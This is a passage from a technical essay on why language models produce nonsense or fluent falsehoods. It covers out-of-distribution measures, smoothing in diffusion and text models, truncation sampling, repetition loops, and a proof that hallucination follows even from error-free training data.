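| Situation | Original claim | Plausible is not true | Drift | Search | Near the data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary answer | Sensible | Sensible, and usually true because writers usually get it right | Sensible, with few chances to go wrong | Sensible if sampled | Sensible |
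| Question about an obscure fact | Well-formed, and as reliable as human writing on the subject | Fluent and of the right kind, but often false | No special problem if the answer is short | No special problem if sampled | Unreliable where the data say little |
| Very long output | Stays sensible, and may even become more normal | Stays fluent, with no more assurance of truth than a short answer | Mistakes build up until the answer is wrong or, in the strong version, garbled | Sensible if sampled | Sensible while the subject and the task stay familiar |
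| Unfamiliar input | Usually a sensible reply, but no guarantee for any particular strange prompt | A reply of the right form that may be false | Goes wrong sooner, if the chance of error per token is higher | Sensible if sampled | Wrong or absurd, unless the model knows the wider field |
| Output trained for reward | No firm prediction, because the training moves the model away from human text | Closer to what raters approve of, and truer only where they can judge | Fewer mistakes per token, but they still build up | High-scoring, and possibly bizarre or harmful where the score is wrong | Better on the trained tasks, with little gain far from them |

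## How to tell whether a text lies inside the training distribution

The in-distribution argument and all four rival views depend on some way to tell what is inside the training distribution. This is fairly easy for an image classifier. If it was trained only on photographs of dogs, a photograph of a cat is out of distribution. A language model has no such obvious out-of-distribution example, because every prompt consists of tokens from the same fixed vocabulary and almost every prompt is a new sequence.

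One writer on an online forum illustrated the puzzle with an invented object called a fnurzle, which is pink, round, noisy, corrugated, sparkly and made of glass. When asked what would happen if someone let go of a fnurzle in a living room, a chatbot answered that it would probably shatter. The answer was sensible even though no training document can have described this event.

If "out of distribution" meant "not in the data word for word", the term would cover nearly everything people write. Suppose a writer has about 20 plausible choices for each token. There are then about 10²⁶ plausible passages of 20 tokens. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) puts the training data of the open model OLMo 2 at 4.6 trillion tokens, so the data can contain at most one in 20 trillion of those passages.

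Someone else in the forum discussion proposed counting an input as out of distribution if it is unusual in a way that can lead to unreasonable answers. But judging an input by the model's answers would make the in-distribution argument true by definition, because any nonsense would prove that the input had been out of distribution, so researchers need a measure they can apply before they see the answer.

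### Perplexity

The obvious measure to try is the probability that the model itself gives to the text. Software runs the text through the model and records the probability of each token that actually comes next. Long texts have tiny probabilities whatever their quality, so researchers usually average the log loss over tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of that average. If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options.

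Perplexity can mislead because a sentence can be improbable for several reasons. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) separates two: people may rarely want to convey the message, or the sentence may express it ungrammatically. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about more than one moon.

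Hu and colleagues pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from five English collections and tested whether probability could separate them. They measured the chance that a random grammatical sentence gets a higher probability than a random ungrammatical one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. It never exceeded 0.75, even with the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3 and after corrections for length and word frequency. In matched pairs, where both sentences convey nearly the same message, the models gave the grammatical one a higher probability about 80% of the time. Perplexity is therefore better for comparing two versions of a sentence than for judging one sentence alone.

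Image models can even assign higher likelihood to an unfamiliar kind of image than to the kind they trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained an image model, Glow, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow's average surprise was 3.464 bits per colour value on new CIFAR-10 photographs, but only 2.389 on photographs of house numbers, which it had never trained on. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. Glow's likelihood for a house number was therefore typically about 2³³⁰⁰ times its likelihood for a new CIFAR-10 photograph.

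The researchers got the same result when they trained Glow on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits. Two other types of model failed the same way, including PixelCNN, which is autoregressive like a language model. In the reverse case, a Glow trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, a 2021 paper, describes the problem as particularly common when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images. But the samples Nalisnick and colleagues drew from Glow were good, so the failure lay in using likelihood as a test, not in what the model produced.

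Text probably has the same problem. A string of 1,700 repetitions of "transom" followed by a question mark would have low perplexity overall, because after a few dozen repetitions the next "transom" is very easy to predict. Yet the forum writer suggested that this string should surely count as out of distribution.

### Too predictable to be typical

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that the house numbers, like the biased coin's 100 heads, have a high likelihood but lie outside the typical set. The remedy is to check whether an input's likelihood is close to the usual value for the training data, instead of only checking that it is high enough. The house numbers fail this check because 2.389 bits is far below the roughly 3.4 that is normal for CIFAR-10.

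This test caught the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases from the earlier paper. But a test based on likelihood alone can't separate two collections whose likelihoods are about the same. In the 2018 experiments, a Glow model trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet gave CIFAR-10 images only slightly higher likelihoods than ImageNet images, so such a test can't easily separate the two.

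For text, Mudireddy and colleagues instead compared a text's average surprise with the average implied by the model's own probabilities. An article from *Harper's Magazine* was several standard deviations too surprising for Llama 3.1 8B, and so was a text by another company's chatbot. The method probably exaggerates this gap because it computes the expected surprise mainly from the 100 most probable tokens at each step, while the article's writer could use any token.

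An excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* failed in the opposite direction. Llama had memorised it so well that its uncertainty about the next token averaged only 0.11 bits, and the actual text was even more predictable than that. So a passage that was almost certainly in the training data lies outside the model's typical set. If Llama sampled the passage, it would probably depart from Carroll's wording after about 100 tokens, because small chances of a different word add up.

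This second test has a serious limitation for the in-distribution argument, because even the model's repetitive samples pass it. Comparing the output with human text, as Cao, Valiant and Liang did, is more informative.

### Nine models and a hundred people

Another approach is to compare models with each other. If two models disagree about which of two sentences is more probable, at least one must be wrong, and people can help decide which. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023) applied this idea to nine models. The two simplest counted sequences of two or three words, two others were older kinds of neural network, and five, including GPT-2, were transformers, the type behind today's chatbots.

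The researchers showed 100 native English speakers pairs of eight-word sentences and asked which one they would be more likely to come across in speech or writing. On random pairs from Reddit, all nine models predicted people's choices about equally well. The researchers then searched for pairs on which two models disagreed. They also created new sentences by replacing words one at a time, so that the sentence became less probable under one model but not under the other.

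Of the nine models, GPT-2 matched people's judgments best overall. But when people had to choose between an original sentence and an altered version that a model rated at least as probable, they usually chose the original. This happened with every model, including GPT-2.

One pair of altered sentences shows how far two measures can disagree. The table gives the logarithm of each sentence's probability, so a number closer to zero means a more probable sentence.

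| Sentence | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| You can reach his stories on an instant. | −64.92 | −59.98 | 10 of 10 |
| Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope. | −40.45 | −90.87 | 0 of 10 |

GPT-2's probabilities put the antelope sentence well inside the distribution. "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand", a real comment from Reddit, has a log probability of only −50.72. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-2 makes the antelope sentence nearly 29,000 times as probable. RoBERTa rates the antelope sentence as the less probable of the two, and all ten people agreed. RoBERTa learned to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides, whereas GPT-2 works from left to right, so the two models can have different weaknesses.

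In the news report *AI models struggle to identify nonsense, says study* (2023), Christopher Baldassano, one of the researchers, described the models as "labeling some sentences as meaningful" that people considered gibberish. The researchers inferred these labels by comparing the probabilities the models gave to sentences, and they had searched for sentences that would make the models fail. The study shows that a relatively high probability is weak evidence that a sentence makes sense, especially if someone found the sentence by searching for high probabilities. It doesn't show that GPT-2 often writes such sentences, because GPT-2 gives even the antelope sentence a probability of only about three in a billion billion.

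Newer models still make some mistakes of this kind. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested 35 base models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, on sentences about possible and impossible events. One pair was "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" and the same sentence ending in "brake". The first event is unlikely but possible. The second is impossible, but "brake" is more closely related to cars. On English pairs like this one, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. In a family of ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, neither greater size nor longer training helped. The models did much better when the possible sentence also described something ordinary, such as a doctor discovering a cure.

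"Explorer" and "brake" are both unlikely endings, and a model sampling the sentence would usually choose neither. As with the antelope, the errors are in the ranking of improbable texts, which matters less for sampling than for search.

Researchers can also ask a model directly for its judgment, which tests a different ability. The results depend on the model and the method. In *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024), ChatGPT-4 was the only model that did better than chance at recognising ungrammatical sentences. *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024) revisited an earlier test in which models had seemed inclined to call every sentence grammatical. With more established methods, this bias disappeared for all but one of the models. In *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting* (2024), GPT-4's ratings of sentence plausibility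 correlated with people's at about 0.76 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. So a model may be able to recognise nonsense when asked, even if its raw probabilities are a poor guide.

### Shared word sequences

Researchers can search the training data for pieces of the text instead of using a model's probabilities. An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens, and a simple measure of novelty is the share of a text's n-grams that never occur in the data. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) gives an example with letters as tokens. If the data consist of "hello" and "world", one of the five letters in "lloyd" is new, as are two of its four pairs, two of its three triples, and both of its four-letter sequences.

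Searching trillions of tokens this way requires a special index. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other in the list, so the software can count them by finding the first and the last. Counting a phrase in 1.4 trillion tokens takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

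OLMoTrace uses the same index to compare a model's answer with its entire training data. It finds stretches of the answer that occur there word for word, keeps the long ones made up of uncommon tokens, and displays up to ten documents for each. In one case OLMo solved a math competition problem, and the tool found one line of its solution in the training data, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. Many people solving the problem would write much the same line. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show what caused the output or support its truth.

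A missing match is just as hard to interpret, because most human writing is new too. The infini-gram paper took human-written documents and removed near copies of them from a collection of 360 billion tokens. For each point in the documents, it then measured the longest run of immediately preceding tokens that also occurred in the collection, and the median was only six tokens. When Llama 2 70B continued the documents, the matches were about as long as those for human text with top-p sampling and longer with greedy decoding.

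If closeness to the training data is judged by the share of word sequences that are new, whether a model's text is closer than human text can depend on the length of the sequences. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), 31% of three-word sequences in unseen human text were new, compared with 17% to 22% in text from models trained on the same collection. Sequences longer than six words were new more often in the models' text than in the human text.

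Exact matching also misses close copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming the variables and functions. Each new name interrupts a match, leaving short fragments that occur in many documents, so the true source no longer ranks first. Paraphrasing an English sentence would presumably cause the same problem.

Conversely, nonsense can consist of familiar pieces. In the Columbia study, the model that counted three-word sequences gave a higher probability to "This will probably the happiest contradicts the hypocrite" than to "You are constantly seeing people play the multi". All ten people chose the second sentence, although it isn't perfect English either.

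### Between the training points, or near them

A neural network turns each text or image into a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A new text might then count as in-distribution if its point lies among those of the training texts. The forum writer considered this idea but found it rather forced.

In geometry, a new point is "among" the training points if it lies inside their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of those points. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. By this definition, a model interpolates when the new point is inside the hull and extrapolates when it is outside.

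*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that with more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training points. The paper cites a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball. As the number of dimensions d grows, a new point is almost certain to be inside the hull if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d training points, and almost certain to be outside if there are fewer. For 100 dimensions, this threshold is about 11 trillion points. New points tend to fall outside because most of the volume of a high-dimensional object lies near its boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains. In a 100-dimensional ball, 63% of the volume is in the outermost 1% of the radius.

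The researchers tested this on real images, using 512 internal features of a trained network. With ten randomly chosen features, 90% of new ImageNet pictures fell inside the hull of a million training pictures, but only 26% did with 20 features and 1% with 30. The new pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, and networks of this kind classify such pictures well, so being outside the hull doesn't indicate that a network will fail. Critics who believe models work only near their data also can't define "near" as "inside the hull", since almost nothing would qualify.

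Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* that this result depends on the choice of space. He trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, then compressed 128 internal features into eight numbers, or even four, without losing accuracy. In this smaller space, most new images did fall inside the hull. But closeness to individual training images predicted the networks' accuracy better than being inside the hull did.

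This gives some support to the view that models do best near their training data, at least for these small image classifiers. Measuring closeness for text still requires choosing a model, a layer and a way to compress the layer's output, and each choice can change which texts are close together.

A simpler method uses a direction instead of a distance. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) averaged a model's internal numbers separately over grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then subtracted one average from the other. They scored new sentences by how far they lay in the resulting direction. In 25 models with up to 14 billion parameters, this score could separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, often even for kinds of error that weren't used to find the direction. It also worked in other languages to some degree. Differences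 in properties such as plausibility couldn't fully explain the result. So a model's internal numbers contain information about grammar that its perplexity mixes with other things. A false or contradictory statement would still pass this test if it were grammatical.

### Building the data on purpose

All the measures so far start from a finished model or a huge collection of text that nobody has read in full. In controlled training, the experimenter creates the data, leaves something out, and tests the model on what is missing. Gary Marcus did this when he trained networks only on even binary numbers.

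A controlled experiment is the most reliable way to show that something is absent from the training data, but the experimenter still has to decide which differences matter. The odd numbers that Marcus left out, for example, still consisted of the familiar digits 0 and 1. Such experiments also tend to use small models and artificial data, so their results may not apply to a model trained on much of the web.

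Researchers can try to remove a subject from a large model's training data, but they need a rule for what to remove. The infini-gram team faced a smaller version of this problem when they deleted near copies of their test documents. They point out that an identical sentence in two documents may be a leak from the test or just a common quotation.

### Which measure each version of the claim needs

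Testing the basic claim, that ordinary samples are rarely garbled, requires measuring how often garbling occurs in random samples from the model at temperature 1. Readers need to judge these samples alongside human texts, without knowing which are which, because people also write some garbled text. A second model or a score like Li and Kim's could help if there are too many texts for readers to judge, but the perplexity of the model under test is a poor measure of the quality of that model's output.

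The model's own probabilities are the right measure for the exact version of the argument, which uses the KL divergence to limit nonsense. The formula averages these probabilities over human text and doesn't use them to judge any single sentence, so the antelope example doesn't affect it.

Claims about long outputs need measurements at successive points in the text, with human writing of the same length for comparison. Testing LeCun's version also requires checking whether the answers are correct.

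None of these measures can test Shanahan's view that plausible text need not be true. A sentence that gives the wrong birthplace for a minor botanist can have low perplexity, a typical amount of surprise, perfect grammar and only familiar phrases, so someone has to look up the botanist to find the error.

Researchers testing what happens when people search for high-scoring outputs need a judge that wasn't used in the search. If GPT-2's probability had been the score, the antelope sentence would have scored higher than the one about rust, and only RoBERTa or the ten people would have shown the mistake.

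To test the view that models work only near their training data, researchers must define "near" before the test. For large models, they can use shared word sequences or distances between internal representations, though the two measures may give different results. Controlled training shows most clearly what was missing from the data, but the model is smaller and more artificial.

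## How a well-fitted model still produces things its data never contained

A language model that gave probability only to word sequences in its training data would fail on almost any new document, because the first unseen sequence would get a probability of zero and make the log loss infinite. A usable model therefore has to spread some probability over sequences it has not seen, which statisticians call smoothing. Some of these are sensible sentences that nobody happened to write, and others are nonsense. The training data contain neither kind, so they don't show clearly which unseen sequences are nonsense.

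Smoothing is easiest to see in older language models, because their designers added it by hand. A 5-gram model predicts each word by counting what followed the previous four words in its data. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* compares a 5-gram model without smoothing to one that also gives every word in the vocabulary a small, equal share of the probability. The unsmoothed model writes text that makes sense locally, since every run of five words comes from the data. The smoothed model's passage about a medical disorder reads normally until a stray word appears, and then continues "ruled restrainedcombeblow uncle cowork". Once the last four words include a stray one, the model has no counts to use, so it picks the next word from the whole vocabulary with equal probability.

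Neural networks smooth without any added mechanism, because they tend to compute similar outputs for similar inputs. This is useful in language, where a network that has often seen "house" in some position also gives probability to "home". Experiments with image models show how the same property leads to impossible results.

### Samples in the gaps

Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to pictures and a network learns to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove it a little at a time, often over hundreds of steps.

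In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a model on single numbers instead of pictures. The training data were 50,000 numbers in three clusters around 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A value of 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest cluster center, so it would practically never occur in the data. They drew 100 million samples from the trained model, and most fell in the clusters, but some fell in the gaps between them. In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with clusters at 1, 1.5 and 2, and about 52 samples in a million fell outside the clusters.

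These samples appear because the network has to imitate a function with sharp jumps. Consider only the clusters at 1 and 2, and ignore their width. If the remaining noise has standard deviation s, the best estimate of the clean value behind a noisy value x is

estimate = 1 + 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − 1.5) / s²)).

Early in the process, with s = 0.5, this estimate rises from 1.45 at x = 1.45 to 1.55 at x = 1.55. Near the end, with s = 0.1, it rises from 1.007 to 1.993 over the same interval. As the noise vanishes, the function becomes a step that assigns everything below 1.5 to the first cluster and everything above it to the second. A network approximates this step with a slope, so its estimate close to 1.5 is between 1 and 2, and a sample that is still near 1.5 in the last steps can stay there.

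Aithal and colleagues tested this explanation by generating samples with the exact function instead of the network's approximation. None of those samples fell in the gaps.

They also found that more training data, more denoising steps and wider gaps between clusters made such samples rarer. When they moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer samples landed between 2 and 4 than between 1 and 2. With 25 clusters in a square grid, stray samples appeared between nearest neighbours but apparently not along the diagonals.

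Bhosale and colleagues made the network's function smoother on purpose, by penalising large parameters during training, and the share of stray samples rose. They also proved a lower limit on the leak. Let S be the steepest slope of the logarithm of the model's probability density, and L the fastest rate at which that slope can change. At a distance d from the region where the data lie, the model's density is at least

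C · exp(−S·d − L·d²/2),

where C is the lowest density at the region's edge. A smoother function has a smaller L and so a higher minimum. At a distance of 0.5, lowering L from 40 to 20 raises the minimum about twelvefold. For any finite S and L the minimum is above zero, so better training can shrink the leak but not close it.

Removing all the smoothness would defeat the purpose of the model. The exact function in the test with three clusters came from the true distribution, which nobody has for real photographs. Developers have only a finite training set, and *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) explains that a diffusion model using the exact function for that set would only reproduce its training examples. In Chen's simplest case, with training points at −1 and 1, every sample from the exact function ends up at one of the two points, while samples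 from a smoothed version also fill the interval between them.

Whether that is creativity or error depends on what the points stand for. The values between photographs of a head turned left and a head turned right may be good new photographs, but the values between two separate clusters are impossible. The two points alone aren't enough to tell which case applies. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) similarly notes that not every blend of separate clusters is a hallucination, and that other researchers have deliberately steered diffusion models towards blends of attributes missing from the data.

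### Repeated shapes and extra fingers

Aithal and colleagues trained a model on small black-and-white images with three columns. The first column could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with a probability of one half, so no training image had the same shape twice. About 5% of the generated images repeated a shape. A model that is otherwise perfect can make this many errors with a KL divergence of only 0.05 nats per image.

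These images were sharp, whereas averaging the pixels of two training images would give a grey blur. The researchers think the blending happens in the network's internal representation. In their two-dimensional map of it, images with a square near the top formed one group, images with a square near the bottom formed another, and images with two squares lay between them. Maps of this kind can distort distances, so this is weaker evidence than the test with the exact function.

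The researchers then trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background. Some of the generated hands had missing fingers, and others had six to eight. The researchers suggest that the same blending explains the extra fingers in pictures from commercial image generators. Nobody can write down the true distribution of photographs of hands, so the decisive test isn't available here. Bhosale and colleagues found that larger errors in the learned function were associated with more malformed hands, but the relationship was moderate (an R² of 0.44, where 1 is a perfect fit).

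The rate of impossible images varies widely with the model and the subject. Bhosale and colleagues trained models on pictures of playing cards and chess positions, which software can check against the rules. One type of diffusion model produced invalid cards 22% of the time and illegal chess positions 71% of the time, while another type produced illegal chess positions only 12% of the time. When the researchers added a training penalty for excessive smoothness, the first type's error rate fell to 2% for cards but only to 56% for chess.

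A filter can also catch many bad samples while the model is generating them. At every step, the network's output implies an estimate of the finished picture. For a normal sample this estimate settles towards the end, but for a sample between clusters it keeps changing. Aithal and colleagues measured the estimate's variance over a range of steps and discarded the samples with the highest values. In the synthetic data, this removed over 95% of the impossible samples and kept about 96% of the good ones. If 5% of the images contain repeated shapes, a filter that removes 95% of the bad images and keeps 95% of the good ones reduces that share to about 0.3%. On about 130 pictures of hands that the researchers had labelled themselves, the filter removed 80% of the malformed hands and kept 81% of the normal ones.

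### Fifty thousand unlikely words

A language model can't produce something halfway between two words, because it has to choose a token from its vocabulary. Smoothing takes a different form in text: tokens that don't fit get small probabilities. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* describes a language model as a mixture,

model = λ · (true distribution) + (1 − λ) · (nearly equal shares for all tokens),

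with λ close to 1. If λ is 0.95 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the second part gives each token a probability of one in a million. That adds up to 5% at every step, so fewer than one passage of 100 tokens in a hundred would contain no token from this part. The mixture is an idealisation, and the size of a real model's tail varies from step to step.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found signs of such a tail in GPT-2. They had the model continue 5,000 web documents by plain sampling, with no tokens excluded. Under the model's own probabilities, human text had a perplexity of 12.4 and the sampled text 22.7. If the model had matched human writing, the two numbers would have been about equal. In one sample, the model continued a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes with animals called "Bolivian Cavalleros" who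 say "Lunch, marge." The researchers blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together receive too much probability.

### Cutting off the tail

Truncation sampling is meant to remove this tail. Besides top-k and top-p, developers can use a newer rule, min-p, which keeps only the tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most probable token's.

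Suppose a model has to continue "She poured the tea into the". Six words are reasonable, and 50,000 others each have a probability of one in a million. The table shows the probabilities after each kind of cut.

| Next word | No cut | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p, one tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 50% | 71% | 54% | 57% |
| mug | 20% | 29% | 22% | 23% |
| pot | 10% | 0 | 11% | 11% |
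| saucer | 8% | 0 | 9% | 9% |
| sink | 4% | 0 | 4% | 0 |
| glass | 3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50,000 others together | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Top-p keeps the most probable words until their total probability reaches 90%, which happens at "sink". Min-p removes every word below 5%, a tenth of the probability of "cup". All three rules remove the tail, but each also removes at least one good word.

Top-p sampling can rule out many valid words when one word is much more likely than the rest. After "Donald", GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 96%, so top-p with p = 0.95 rules out every other Donald's surname. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* proposes a cutoff that depends on how spread out the model's probabilities are. People preferred the endings of long documents generated with this rule to those generated with top-p, by 53% to 40%.

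Any token with a probability above one in a million in the mixture also has some probability in the true distribution, so a cutoff at that level removes every token that is there only because of smoothing. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that cutting off tokens below a probability threshold can give this kind of guarantee. The guarantee applies only to single tokens, so a text can still contradict itself.

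### The likeliest word, over and over

Always choosing the most likely token, called greedy decoding, avoids unlikely tokens but can make a model repeat itself. Holtzman and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 by counting how many passages of up to 200 tokens ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. With greedy decoding, 74% did, compared with 0.36% with top-p sampling and 0.28% for human text.

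Part of the reason is that people don't choose the most predictable word every time, just as a biased coin rarely lands heads 100 times in a row. Repetition also reinforces itself. Each time a phrase recurred, GPT-2 gave it a higher probability of recurring again, and this happened with the vast majority of phrases tested, even randomly chosen ones.

Truncation can make it harder for a model to escape a loop. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* took the openings of popular Wikipedia biographies and repeated the last three tokens five more times, so that one ended with a string of "and media proprietor". The large version of GPT-2 kept repeating in 47% of its continuations with top-p, compared with 26% with the rule that depends on the model's uncertainty. Once the next word of the loop has a probability above p, top-p removes every alternative.

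Loops became less common as models and their training data improved, but they returned with models that write a long chain of thought. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested several such models on problems from a mathematics competition. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 30% of its answers, while the larger model whose answers it had learned from looped in only 4%. A perfect copy would have looped no more often than the original, so the paper concluded that errors in learning were a key cause.

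They show how such an error can arise from spreading probability too widely. Suppose the larger model takes the correct next step in a proof 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. The smaller model learns when to restate a fact, but can't tell which of five possible next steps is correct. It minimizes its log loss by dividing the 70% equally among them, which gives each step 14%. Restating the fact, at 30%, is then the most likely single option, so greedy decoding chooses it every time. A higher temperature breaks most loops, but it doesn't correct the probabilities, and the smaller models still wrote much longer answers than the larger one.

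The problem persists in newer tests. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that greedy decoding did worst on two sets of mathematics problems, and 50–61% of its chains of thought ended in a loop.

### Whether current models still need truncation

For short answers at ordinary temperatures, truncation doesn't clearly improve many current models' accuracy. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen open models on school mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions. On six models whose accuracy was stable, no truncation rule clearly improved on plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, and the largest gain was 3.3 percentage points. However, 50 questions per task were too few to rule out a gain of up to 9 points. Llama-3.1-8B was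 an exception, as its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions had already dropped at temperature 1, and two of the rules raised it by about 11 points.

Long texts are harder to keep coherent. Roush and colleagues asked nine models for pieces of at least 2,000 words at temperature 1, and another language model rated their coherence. With plain sampling, 78% of the pieces stayed coherent and free of endless loops, versus 92% with top-p. On long structured tasks such as turning a web page into a table, which software graded by fixed rules, plain sampling scored 23% and top-p 29%. So unlikely tokens still make the output somewhat worse even at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded, where the in-distribution argument strictly applies.

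Raising the temperature has a much larger effect. At temperature 2, each token's probability becomes proportional to the square root of its original value. In the tea example, the 50,000 stray words then hold 96% of the probability instead of 5%. Top-p with p = 0.9 has to keep about 44,800 words to reach 90%, and nearly all of them are absurd. Top-k with k = 50 keeps 44 stray words with a combined probability of 2%, enough to put at least one in most passages of 100 tokens. Min-p keeps only the six good words.

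Roush and colleagues observed much the same at one step of a science-fiction story by Llama-3.1-8B. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the number of tokens that top-p kept from 4 to 51,845, while the number min-p kept rose only from 4 to 8. They also had Qwen3.5-9B try to fix 100 real software bugs. At temperature 1 it fixed 33 to 37 of them under every rule. At temperature 2 it fixed none with plain sampling, top-k or top-p, because its commands turned into garbled text within a few turns. It fixed 16 with min-p and 51 with top-nσ, a rule whose choice of tokens doesn't change with temperature. The trained model was the same each time, so whether its output makes sense depends partly on the sampling rule as well as on training.

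No sampling rule in these experiments solved both problems. Several models wrote up to 16,000 tokens at temperature 1, and could stop but were asked to continue. With plain sampling, 4% of the texts ended in a loop, compared with 50% with top-p. But the texts written with plain sampling started out worse, with an average rating of 4.2 out of 10, compared with 5.6 for top-p.

These results are weaker evidence about training on human text than they may seem, because both studies used models with further training to follow instructions, which can change the tail. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B started from the same base model and differ only in their later training. But when La Rosa raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 under plain sampling, Hermes lost 19 points on the multiple-choice questions and Llama lost 38. Neither study included closed commercial models. Roush and colleagues say the providers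 of those models don't let users control the sampling rule.

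## Why fluent falsehoods arise even from error-free data

A sampling rule that cuts off absurd words can't filter out a wrong birthday. Suppose a model has learned that a date follows "Her birthday is", but this person's birthday never appeared in its training data. The model then gives all 365 dates about the same probability. If each date is a single token, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps 329 of them, and greedy decoding picks one that is almost certainly wrong. The wrong date breaks no pattern in the training data, unlike a generated hand with six fingers, which breaks a pattern that thousands of photographs share.

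In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. The paper, a version of which *Nature* published in April 2026, argues that training would lead to errors like these even if every sentence in the data were true.

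### Recognising a valid statement

The argument compares producing true statements with recognising them. Kalai and colleagues leave garbled strings aside and divide the plausible ones into a set V of valid strings and a set E of errors, which contain |V| and |E| strings. The training distribution produces only valid strings. The probability that the model produces a string from E is called err.

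The Is-It-Valid problem is a quiz in which each question shows one string and the player decides whether it is valid. Half the strings come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors, with every error equally likely. The player's share of wrong decisions is err_iiv, which would be 1/2 for someone who guessed at random.

A language model can serve as the player. For each string, software computes the probability that the model gives it, and accepts the string as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any model

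err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

So if a model's probabilities don't separate true statements from false ones, the model has to produce false ones. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration, the gap between how often the training distribution and the model each produce a string above the threshold.

Half the quiz consists of valid strings and half of errors, so 2·err_iiv equals the share of errors the software accepts plus the share of valid text it rejects.

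Every error the software accepts has a probability above 1/|E|. If it accepts 50 errors out of 1,000, each has a probability above 1/1,000, so the model's total probability of producing one of those 50 is above 5%. The share of errors the software accepts is therefore never higher than the model's probability of producing an error.

The share of valid text rejected is the probability that the training distribution produces a string at or below the threshold. By the definition of δ, the model produces such strings with at least that probability minus δ. At most |V| of these strings are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones contribute at most |V|/|E|, and the rest are errors. Adding the two shares gives 2·err_iiv ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ, which is the same inequality rearranged.

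Training on log loss tends to make δ small. Suppose the strings above the threshold make up 70% of the training text but only 60% of the model's output. Raising all their probabilities by the same factor would lower the loss, so training moves the model in that direction. Kalai and colleagues cite GPT-4, whose base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning.

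Unlike LeCun's argument, this proof does not depend on the model writing one token at a time. The same limit would apply to a model that produced whole sentences at once.

### A thousand birthdays

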